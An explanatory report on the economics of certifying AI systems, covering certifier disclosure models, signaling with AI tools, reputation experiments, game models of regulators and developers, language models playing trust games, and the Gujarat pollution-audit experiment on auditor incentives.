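Even an honest certifier that charges sellers may not tell buyers much. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Suppose the value of sellers' products is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the certifier passes every applicant and charges 50. If buyers assume a product without a certificate is worthless, every seller pays. Certified products are then worth 50 on average, so the certifier collects everything buyers pay, and buyers learn nothing. If it instead published exact scores and charged everyone the same fee, its best fee would be 25. Only the better half of sellers would apply, and it would earn 12.5 per seller, averaged over all sellers.

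Stahl and Strausz point out that this result depends on two assumptions. The first is that all worthwhile trade would take place without a certifier, so that certification only changes who gets the money. In the lemons example, giving everyone a certificate would keep the price at 60, trustworthy developers would still leave the market, and the certificate would be worth nothing. A certifier in such a market has to reveal something before anyone will pay it. The second assumption is that every certificate costs the same. If the certifier could charge each seller a fee equal to its score, it would again earn 50 per seller, but it would reveal everything.

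Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, studied sellers who can choose how good their products are. They found that a certifier leads these sellers to improve quality, though not to the level they would choose if buyers could see it for themselves.

Real certifiers often reveal little beyond a pass. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on certification, reports that certifiers giving pass/fail labels to paying firms, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, mandatory for large appliances, gives actual energy use and expected cost. Withholding detail fits Lizzeri's model but doesn't confirm it, because a certifier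 might also choose a simple label so that more people understand it.

### When only some users can read a certificate

A detailed certificate does little for a developer whose customers can't interpret it. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model this problem for AI vendors in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and contains no data. Two firms each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality model. The high-quality model makes fewer errors but is slower, costs more to run and requires an initial investment. A firm that has built one can pay for truthful certification, and the more it spends, the more users understand the certificate. Both firms then set their prices. Users who understand the certificate take reliability into account, while the others look only at price and speed. Each user also leans towards one firm for other reasons, such as familiarity.

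Let v be the value of the better model's reliability to a user, s the share of users who understand the certificate, d the cost of the delay to a user, c the extra running cost per user, and t the strength of users' leanings. If only one firm offers high quality, its profit per user in the market, before investment and certification costs, is

(3t + sv − d − c)² / 18t.

The low-quality firm earns (3t − sv + d + c)² / 18t. If both firms offer the same quality, each earns t/2, minus the investment if both have invested.

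For example, let t = 10, v = 30, d = 3 and c = 6, and suppose that 20% of users understand a certificate without any effort by the firm. If raising that share by x costs 20x², the high-quality firm does best to spend 1.8 and raise it to 50%. It then charges 18, its rival charges 8, and it gets 60% of the market. With an investment of I, a firm's profit is:

| | Rival offers low quality | Rival offers high quality |
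|---|---|---|
| **Firm offers low quality** | 5 | 3.2 |
| **Firm offers high quality** | 5.4 − I | 5 − I |

If the investment is above 1.8, both firms sell low quality, because neither would gain from high quality whatever its rival did. Yet society would be better off with one high-quality firm for any investment up to about 10.8. Zhang and colleagues call the situation between 1.8 and 10.8 a quality trap, because every firm sells the worse technology even though a better one exists and is worth building. Between 0.4 and 1.8, the firms are in something like an assurance game, and neither wants to be the first to choose high quality.

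Zhang and colleagues attribute the trap to users who benefit from reliability without having considered it when they chose, but that explains only part of the trap in this example. If every user understood the certificate at no cost to the firm, a firm facing a low-quality rival would invest up to 9.45, instead of 0.4. High quality would then be worth building for any investment up to about 16.6, so a trap would remain between those two figures, because price competition passes much of the benefit on to users and the investing firm can't recover it. Better labels would help but might not be enough. Zhang and colleagues also consider liability, which can work even when nobody reads certificates. If each user of a low-quality model cost its seller an extra 3 in expected damages, the trap would start at 2.8 instead of 1.8.

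The model also assumes that users who can't interpret a certificate learn nothing from seeing that a firm has one. Someone who can't follow an audit report might still recognise a pass mark, or ask someone who understands the report. The size of the trap depends heavily on how many users do this, which the model gives no way to predict.

### When AI makes evidence cheap to produce

Spence's condition requires that evidence of quality cost the better type less. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) uses a model to show that AI tools can weaken this advantage. In its leading example, a job applicant writes a cover letter, and the employer sees the letter but not how the applicant produced it. AI saves weaker applicants more effort per unit of quality because writing without it is harder for them, although editing its output is also harder for them.

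Suppose passing for strong instead of weak is worth 100 to an applicant. Writing by hand, each unit of letter quality costs a weak applicant 10 and a strong one 6. Without AI, strong applicants can prove themselves with a letter of quality 10, which costs them 60 and would cost a weak applicant 100. An AI subscription priced at 24 then reduces the cost per unit to 2 for weak applicants and 1 for strong ones. Subscribing lowers the total cost for weak applicants above a quality of 3, but for strong ones only above 4.8.

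If 90% of applicants are strong, letters no longer separate them from weak ones. Everyone sends a letter of quality 3, which costs weak applicants 30 and strong ones, who still write by hand, 18. The employer learns nothing from the letters, so it treats each applicant as 90% likely to be strong, which is worth 90 to the applicant. A strong applicant would gain another 10 by standing out, but a slightly better letter wouldn't show that they are strong, because the extra quality now costs weak applicants less than strong ones. The strong applicant's cost advantage is larger than it was at quality 3 only above a quality of 12, and a letter that good costs them 18 more, which exceeds the gain of 10.

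Separation fails when weak applicants find the common letter worth its cost and standing out would cost strong applicants more than they would gain. The second condition is easier to meet when most applicants are strong, because an average assessment is then nearly as good as the top one. If only half of the applicants were strong, standing out would be worth 50 and separation would survive. But proving oneself would take a letter of quality 38 instead of 10 and, despite the AI, cost strong applicants 62 instead of 60. Vaccari also finds that separation survives when several providers compete with identical tools and charge no subscription, only the computing cost of each use.

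*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. The market can still learn everyone's ability, but purchases by less able workers force more able ones to submit more. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able work harder than they would without it. If the output has no value except as a signal, as with a student's essay, no worker gains from AI in this equilibrium and most lose. As AI output becomes almost free, workers stop making any effort, and every worker ends up no better off than the least able one.

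There is some evidence that signals weaken in practice. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an estimate by Cui and colleagues (2025) that the link between cover letter quality and the chance of a callback weakened by half after an AI writing tool became available, while employers paid more attention to work histories. Vaccari cites a 2026 study in which AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most.

Neither model deals with audits, so applying either to compliance paperwork is an inference. Suppose a certifier relies mainly on documents, with V = 100, h = 0.9, f = 0.6 and a fee of 20. Describing real safety practices costs a trustworthy developer 10, and inventing convincing ones costs an untrustworthy developer 60. The untrustworthy developer would pay 80 in all for an expected gain of 60, so it doesn't apply. If AI cuts these preparation costs to 5 and 10, the untrustworthy developer would pay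 only 30 in all and would apply. A fee above 50 would keep it out again, and trustworthy developers would still apply at any fee up to 85. But if AI made invented documents as cheap and as convincing as real ones, no fee would separate the two kinds of developer. AI might instead save trustworthy developers more work, for example by collecting their existing records, which would widen the range of workable fees.

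Certifiers could also rely more on evidence that AI can't easily produce. In Vaccari's model, this evidence is a supervised work trial, and a long enough trial separates strong applicants from weak ones whatever AI can write. The closest equivalent in an audit is probably a test run by the auditor. But a limited increase in such evidence may not help. In one of Vaccari's examples, 95% of applicants are strong, and the employer can at first tell strong from weak by their letters, without a trial. If the employer has to offer a trial 90% as long as it would take to separate the applicants without letters, the AI provider earns more by serving weak applicants instead of strong ones. All applicants then submit the same evidence, and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

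## How reputation sustains trust in developers and in those who check them

A developer that cares only about money may still behave well if mistreating today's customers would cost it tomorrow's. Suppose a firm earns r per period for as long as customers trust it. It can also exploit them once, which brings t in that period and nothing afterwards, because nobody deals with it again. Let δ be the firm's *discount factor*, the value it places today on one unit of money due next period. Staying honest is worth r + δr + δ²r and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − δ). The firm therefore stays honest if r/(1 − δ) is at least t, or

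δ ≥ 1 − r/t.

If r is 5 and t is 20, δ has to be at least 0.75. The vendor in the hospital's trust game earned 10 by honouring trust and 50 by exploiting it, so it would need a δ of at least 0.8. At that value or higher, the hospital can rely on a vendor it knows to be self-interested, which it could not do when they dealt only once.

### What shortens a firm's horizon

The discount factor reflects both a firm's patience and its chance of staying in business. If a firm values next year's money at 95% of this year's but has only a 75% chance of still being in business, its effective δ is about 0.71, and with r = 5 and t = 20 it exploits its customers. A plan to leave the market also lowers δ, as does a manager who expects to move on before customers discover the exploitation.

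Cheating is also more attractive when customers are slow to discover it. If they take k periods to notice, the firm collects t in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − r/t. For r = 5 and t = 20, the necessary δ rises from 0.75 to 0.93 if customers take four periods to notice instead of one.

A firm that can return under a new name has even less to lose. If it cheats, stays out of the market for three periods and then regains everyone's trust, it earns 20 every four periods. An honest firm earning 5 per period makes the same total, but the cheating firm gets the money sooner, so it prefers to cheat at any discount factor below 1.

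When everyone knows which period is the last, a self-interested firm would exploit its customers in that period, so they refuse to buy. This leaves the firm with no future sales to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first period. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that cooperation can still survive if buyers think a few sellers would deliver even without an incentive. Self-interested sellers can then profit from imitating those sellers until shortly before the end.

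### Strangers, strangers with records, and partners

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, tested how well reputation works in practice. They had 144 students trade for 30 rounds, alternating between buyer and seller. If the buyer chose not to buy, each player got 35 cents. If the buyer bought and the seller shipped, each got 50 cents. If the seller kept the money without shipping, the seller got 70 cents and the buyer got nothing.

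In the strangers market, buyers never met the same seller twice and knew nothing about the seller's past. The feedback market used the same pairings, but buyers saw the seller's complete shipping record. In the partners market, the same two people traded throughout. The table shows how often buyers bought, both overall and from newcomers (sellers who had not yet received an order).

| Market | All purchase decisions | Decisions about newcomers |
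|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 65% |
| Feedback | 56% | 77% |
| Partners | 83% | 93% |

In *Trust among Internet Traders* (2004), Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels found that completed trades were 2.8 times as common in a market with feedback as in a market of strangers without it, and 1.8 times as common among partners as in the feedback market. Trust declined steadily in the strangers market, and they conclude that sellers' own wish to be trustworthy can't sustain trade without a feedback system. However, each market had only three sessions, and when they compared sessions, the difference in buying between the strangers and feedback markets was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08).

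In both markets with records, trade held up until it collapsed in the last two rounds. Most sellers had evidently been shipping to protect their future sales, although a few still shipped when they had no future sales left.

Standard theory predicts that feedback will support as much trade as repeated dealings between the same buyer and seller, because a seller should care only that future buyers will know what it did, whoever they are. Feedback worked less well, and one of the two reasons Bolton and colleagues give is that buyers judged sellers partly by what other sellers had done to them, so honest sellers lost sales because others had cheated. When a seller had shipped its last order, buyers bought about 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived and 58% if it had not.

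The other reason is that buying from a newcomer lost money on average but created a record that later buyers could use. Between partners, the buyer who took this risk also benefited from what it revealed. A buyer needed at least a 70% chance of delivery to break even. The average payoffs imply that newcomers shipped 62% of the time, compared with about 80% for sellers who had shipped their last order and 34% for those who had failed to ship it.

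A certificate could help a newcomer because it doesn't depend on earlier customers. To raise the chance of delivery from 62% to 70%, an audit would have to pass honest newcomers about 1.4 times as often as dishonest ones. Even a fairly lax audit might achieve that. The calculation assumes that newcomers' intentions are fixed when the auditor checks them.

The feedback in this experiment was always accurate. On real platforms, traders rate each other and may answer a good rating with a good one or a bad rating with a bad one. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010), in *Engineering Trust*, use eBay and laboratory data to report that this reciprocity distorts ratings and reduces trust.

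### Why a regulator would enforce the rules

Customers can punish a developer only if someone discovers what it did. They often rely on a regulator or auditor to find out, but that body may prefer to avoid the expense. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with three populations: users, developers (called "creators" in the paper) and regulators, which may be private audit firms. Users decide whether to trust and use an AI system, developers whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. Players in each population copy others who earn more.

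The table uses values from their simulations. Each side gains 4 when a user adopts a system. A developer loses 0.5 by complying and 1.5 if caught breaking the rules. A regulator loses 0.5 by enforcing the rules, plus another 0.5 if it has to punish someone. The *risk factor* ε is the fraction of the normal benefit that a user gets from an unsafe system, and it is negative if the system does harm.

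| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Complies | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Violates | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Trusts | Violates | Doesn't enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |
| Doesn't trust | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't trust | Complies | Doesn't enforce | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
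| Doesn't trust | Violates | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't trust | Violates | Doesn't enforce | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the other two do, the regulator earns more by not enforcing. In general, let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply, c the cost of enforcement and v the cost of punishing. A regulator that enforces instead of doing nothing changes its payoff by

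−c − x(1 − y)v,

which is negative for every x and y. The developer's fine doesn't appear in this expression, so raising it doesn't help. The regulator's income depends on adoption, but users can't tell a regulator that enforces from one that doesn't, so enforcing brings it no extra income.

If z is the share of regulators that enforce, complying changes a developer's payoff by 1.5xz − 0.5. Once no regulator enforces, complying lowers the payoff by 0.5, so developers stop complying. At a risk factor of −4, users stand to lose four times what they could gain, as the hospital did, so they trust only if more than 80% of developers comply. When no developer complies, users reject any system with a negative risk factor. If the risk factor is positive, they adopt unsafe systems because even those are of some use to them. A government bonus for catching violators can revive enforcement, but only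 while some developers are still violating the rules.

### When users can see the regulator's record

Alalawi and colleagues then let users see whether a regulator has a good record and trust only if it does. A regulator that doesn't enforce now loses its income from adoption. With the same values and no government bonus, enforcing changes its payoff by

4x − 0.5 − 0.5x(1 − y).

If every developer complies, regulators benefit from enforcing when more than one user in eight is willing to trust on these terms. Even if every regulator enforces, developers benefit from complying only when more than a third of users are willing to trust, because a developer without customers pays no fine for violating the rules but would still bear the cost of complying. Trust can therefore stay low in a market that starts with few willing users. However, in simulations where players occasionally tried something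 new at random, conditional trust led to safe development, enforcement and full trust.

Reputation fails to sustain trust when enforcement is expensive. If enforcement costs a regulator 5 instead of 0.5, the regulator loses 1 even when every user trusts and every developer complies, because adoption brings it only 4. In simulations with this cost and a negative risk factor, meaning that unsafe systems harm users, trust, enforcement and safe development never appeared. With a positive risk factor, meaning that unsafe systems still benefit users, conditional trust reduced adoption because users gave up those systems. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for the most advanced AI systems, since evaluators need the same computing hardware and scarce experts as the developers.

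The model implies that buyers need to distinguish between certifiers as well as between developers. If all certificates look alike to buyers, a careful certifier spends more than a careless one but gets no more business. Alalawi and colleagues recommend public registers that show which evaluations cover which AI systems. They also suggest that evaluators announce their planned tests in advance, so that outsiders can judge how thorough the evaluations were.

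### Language models in the same game

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play this game instead of simulating players who copy each other. In each run, three instances of the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, took the roles of user, developer and regulator. They received a description of the payoffs in words and could not communicate with each other. Enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff by 0.5 or 5, the risk factor was −0.1 or 0.2, and the bonus for catching a violator varied.

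The table compares results for a single round in which users could make their trust depend on the regulator's record.

| Cost of enforcement | Alalawi and colleagues' model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Trust, compliance and enforcement | Mostly trust, compliance and enforcement | No trust, compliance or enforcement |
| 5 | Little lasting trust | Mostly trust and compliance | No trust, compliance or enforcement |

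GPT-4o matched the theory when the cost of enforcement was low, and Mistral Large matched it when the cost was high. When users could not see the regulator's record, GPT-4o mostly refused to trust when playing a user but often enforced when playing a regulator, especially when the bonus was high. At the high enforcement cost, Mistral Large still tended to trust, comply and enforce when the record was hidden, so letting its users see the record made the outcome worse.

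The results were different in games of ten rounds. When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while users trusted little throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation dipped at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes picked up from their training data, but they did not test this. Since the two models reacted in opposite ways to the same information, neither is a good guide to how people or firms would react.

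Newer models also cooperated more with partners who had a better reputation, though in a simpler game. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models were first told either that a questionnaire had classed the partner as cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. They cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with those described as competitive. How the partner played mattered much more. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones.

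In the last round against a generous partner, when the models knew the game was ending, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if the partner had a bad one. Each model had only ten runs per condition, and the scripted partners could not adapt. Still, someone who deals with an AI agent over a fixed period can't assume that an agent with a cooperative record will keep cooperating until the end.

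### Trust as checking less often

In the models so far, trust means adoption. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead defines trust as checking a partner less often. By this definition, a user who adopts a chatbot but verifies every answer doesn't trust it much.

In a model by Bashir and colleagues, a user and a developer can interact for ten rounds. Some users adopt the system without ever checking it, some never adopt it, and some check every round and stop using it after finding it unsafe. Others check every round until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, then only a quarter of the time. (The model also includes users who check less after repeated bad experiences.) The table shows average payoffs per round, the user's first, for one set of values used in the paper. A check costs e, complying costs the developer 0.5, and authorities impose a penalty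 of 0.1 for each round in which someone uses an unsafe system.

| User | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts, never checks | 4, 3.5 | −0.8, 3.9 |
| Checks every round | 4 − e, 3.5 | −0.08 − e, 0.39 |
| Checks less after three good rounds | 4 − 0.475e, 3.5 | −0.08 − e, 0.39 |
| Never adopts | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Developers are safe only because some users check. If a share s of users adopts without checking and everyone else checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9s + 0.39(1 − s) per round, which exceeds the safe developer's 3.5 once s is above about 89%. Just over 11% of users checking is therefore enough to protect everyone else. But as long as developers are safe, each user does best by never checking, because that saves money.

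Simulations by Bashir and colleagues show how trust in developers can break down when the cost of checking their systems rises. At a low cost per check, developers converged on safe systems. At a cost of 0.5, the population alternated between safe and unsafe development. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted systems without checking them. Developers then switched to unsafe systems, and users stopped adopting them. Bashir and colleagues conclude that developers can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them fully.

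Three outcomes can last in the model: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. The safe outcome is stable only if the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the cost of complying. With a penalty above 0.5, developers do better by building safe systems even if no user ever checks, because the model assumes that authorities penalise violations even when users don't find them. Below that level, low-cost checks can keep developers building safe systems for a long time, but users still have a small incentive to stop checking.

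Safe development was more durable when Bashir and colleagues simulated users who learned from their own experience and occasionally tried other strategies. Some users then kept checking even when checks were costly. With a 1% rate of experimentation, safe development largely survived a checking cost of 1 but disappeared at a cost of 2. With a 10% rate, 56% of developers remained safe even at a cost of 2.

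### A label that persuades buyers to stop checking

A label gives buyers a reason to check less, which can change how the developer behaves once it has the label. Suppose 30% of buyers check for themselves. With the values above, an unsafe developer would earn about 2.85 per round, so the developer stays safe and gets a certificate it deserves. If two-thirds of these buyers then stop checking because of the certificate, only 10% still check. Although the certificate was accurate when issued, an unsafe developer would now earn 3.55, slightly more than the safe developer's 3.5.

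The certifier can prevent this if it keeps checking after issuing the certificate. Suppose buyers don't check for themselves, but all leave as soon as the certifier withdraws the certificate. If the certifier catches an unsafe developer after k of the ten rounds, the developer earns an average of 3.9k/10 per round over all ten. That is less than 3.5 if k is at most eight. Occasional inspections could therefore replace many separate checks by buyers, but a single audit at the start could not.

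A label may also keep buyers vigilant by making checks easier. Bashir and colleagues count looking up how regulators have audited a system as a form of checking, and they list accessible audits among the ways to make checking easier. Buyers keep pressure on the developer if they regularly confirm that a certificate is still valid or read the latest audit report, but not if they see a badge once and never look again.

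Buyers' own checks also provide evidence about the certifier. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users see the regulator's record at no cost, but in practice someone has to discover that a certified product is bad. If buyers stop checking, a careless certifier can keep its good record for longer. As with buying from a newcomer, whoever checks bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. For example, a hospital that tests a certified sepsis tool on its own patient records and publishes the results pays for evidence about both the vendor and the certifier that other hospitals can use.

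## What happens when the audited firm pays the auditor

An auditor that a firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a firm that fails an audit can hire someone else next time. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that the leading proposals for licensed private verifiers would typically let AI developers choose and pay the bodies that certify them. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from a two-year field experiment that changed it for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

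### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring the more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

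Prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. In interviews, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

To check the auditors' reports, Duflo and colleagues had engineers from independent colleges repeat the measurements at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles and that 73% were just below it, at 75 to 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% were above the limit and only 19% were just below it. Auditors had apparently made up readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

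### Assigned auditors, central pay and back-checks

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, 240 of them kept hiring their own auditors. The other 233 each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work. Engineers also repeated a random 20% of these auditors' measurements in unannounced visits (*back-checks*), usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

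The table compares the two arrangements at the end of the second year, with all pollutants combined. The last two rows can be calculated from the first two, assuming auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
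| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Probability that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The reform thus reduced the overstatement of compliance from 28.8 to 5.4 percentage points, or by about 80%. At the hospital's reliance threshold of 0.8, someone could have relied on the reformed audits but not on the ordinary ones. If auditors did fail some readings that were within the limit, both false pass rates were higher than the table shows. About three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, and adjusting for this lowers the reform's estimated effect from 23 to 19 points.

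Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The reform therefore didn't work simply by selecting more honest auditors, since the same firms reported more truthfully when they were assigned. Knowing who hired an auditor and on what terms may be more useful than knowing its general reputation for honesty.

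### What the plants did in response

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants with reformed audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped.

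The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found readings of up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off a plant's electricity. For readings above ten times the limit, more than 70% were. An honest audit therefore threatened the worst polluters most, and a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to change.

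Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Shopping for a good rating

Letting firms choose their auditors can mislead buyers even if every auditor is honest. In the hospital example, 90% of trustworthy and 10% of untrustworthy vendors passed the audit. Suppose a vendor that fails can keep the failure secret and try another auditor, up to three in total. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, 99.9% of trustworthy and 27.1% of untrustworthy vendors can get at least one pass. A vendor with a label then has a 0.79 probability of being trustworthy, just below the hospital's threshold, so the hospital no longer buys. A high enough fee for each attempt would prevent this, as it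 would for repeat applications to a single certifier.

Credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, face the same problem when a bond's issuer chooses and pays the agency that rates it. The issuer wants a high rating, and a strict agency risks losing business to a more lenient one.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest this pressure affects ratings. Griffin and Tang compared the judgements of two teams at the same agency on collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of loans or bonds. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when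 the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Many countries use credit ratings in regulation, so an issuer may need a rating even if investors doubt it. A rating agency that loses investors' trust by issuing inaccurate ratings is therefore less likely to lose its customers. A certificate required by law could have the same problem.

Reforms in the United States let audited firms keep choosing their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront for ratings. An agency's fee then depends less on whether the issuer likes the rating, but the agency still wants the issuer's next contract. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, in every market they knew of, the audited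 firm hired its auditor directly.

### Paying private regulators of AI

Even if the audited firm doesn't choose its auditor, someone must decide what to pay the auditor for. A government might pay auditors only for the violations they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model to argue that this would fail in a market where private regulators oversee AI firms.

In the model, AI firms race to bring a new capability to market. A firm that skips safety work is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If skipping safety work makes firms 1.5 times as fast, they would earn more in total by all doing it when the risk of disaster is above about 33%, but competition keeps them skipping it until the risk reaches about 78%. When the risk is between these two figures, a regulator that catches unsafe firms and slows them down can make everyone better off.

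In Bova and colleagues' model, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe firm 60% of the time, while a careless one never does but earns 1 unit more because it saves the cost of proper testing. The government can't tell the two apart, and paying both the same amount wouldn't make regulators more thorough. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. Under a *bounty*, the government pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe firm. Under a *vigilant incentive*, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that miss an unsafe firm.

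The table shows what a regulator earns when either payment is 1.2. Some firms are safe only if they see that their regulator is thorough. When firms are always unsafe, a regulator keeps the vigilant payment only if it catches both competing firms, and a thorough regulator does this 36% of the time.

| AI firms | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
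| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A bounty fails because a thorough regulator deters the violations it would be paid to find. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. Above about 1.67, a bounty would make thoroughness profitable for regulators while firms remained unsafe. But thorough regulators would lead firms to switch to safe development, and the regulators would then lose their income. They would become careless, and firms would become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues compare these complacent regulators to the credit-rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

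With the vigilant incentive, a regulator is paid for deterring violations as well as for catching them. When firms adjust their conduct to the regulator, a thorough one earns 0.2 and a careless one loses its payment. In general, if c is the extra cost of being thorough and q is the probability that a careless regulator catches an unsafe firm, the payment has to exceed

c / (1 − q²).

With c = 1, this is 1 if careless regulators catch no unsafe firms and 1.33 if they catch half of them, because careless regulators keep their payment more often when they catch more unsafe firms.

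The vigilant incentive doesn't keep every regulator thorough. If firms are safe whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator keeps the full payment and saves the cost of testing. Regulators then become less thorough, which lets firms return to unsafe development. If firms are always unsafe, a regulator profits from being thorough only when the payment is above about 2.8. Bova and colleagues advise against very large payments because regulators would then also slow down firms whose risks are low enough to be worth taking.

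The same concern determines how good detection should be. In the model, if regulators slow the firms they catch to half the speed of a safe firm, a detection rate of about 60% brings firms' behaviour closest to what is best for society. Lower rates deter too little dangerous development, while higher rates also deter risks worth taking. With harsher penalties, a lower rate would be enough. But the 60% figure is based only on the firms' own gains and losses. If unsafe AI also causes large harm to others, for example equal to 20% of the benefits of having the technology early, overregulation matters much less and higher detection rates are justified. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell in advance what rate real regulators would achieve.

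Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, the peer-reviewed version, reach the same main conclusions, although they call the regulators "auditors" and bounties "adversarial incentives". They also test several variations:

- Paying 20% of the incentive as a bounty destabilises the market, while 10% only slightly weakens the benefits.
- With ten AI firms instead of 50, fewer auditors are thorough where the risks call for it, so the incentive may work less well for the small group of developers at the frontier.
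- A large enough penalty for auditors who fail to prevent a disaster nearly eliminates careless auditing, except where the risks are very low.

### Who chooses, who pays and who re-checks

The vigilant incentive depends on someone finding the violations that regulators miss, and the model assumes the government always finds them. If it found only one in five, a careless regulator would keep its payment 80% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 5, instead of 1, to make thoroughness worthwhile.

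The experiment in Gujarat can't isolate the effect of back-checks, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together with random assignment and central pay. They have some weaker evidence on the individual parts. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The bonus depended on back-checks, and it resembled a vigilant incentive more than a bounty, since auditors could earn it by reporting accurately on a clean plant.

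Near the end of the experiment, engineers also began back-checking plants that had hired their own auditors. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked then reported more accurately on such plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. This suggests that back-checking can help without the other changes, but Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative, and they did not assign these back-checks entirely at random.

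Changing who pays would probably achieve the least by itself. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would attract more business even if a central fund paid them. Without back-checks, an auditor could also collect a higher fee and invent the readings as before.

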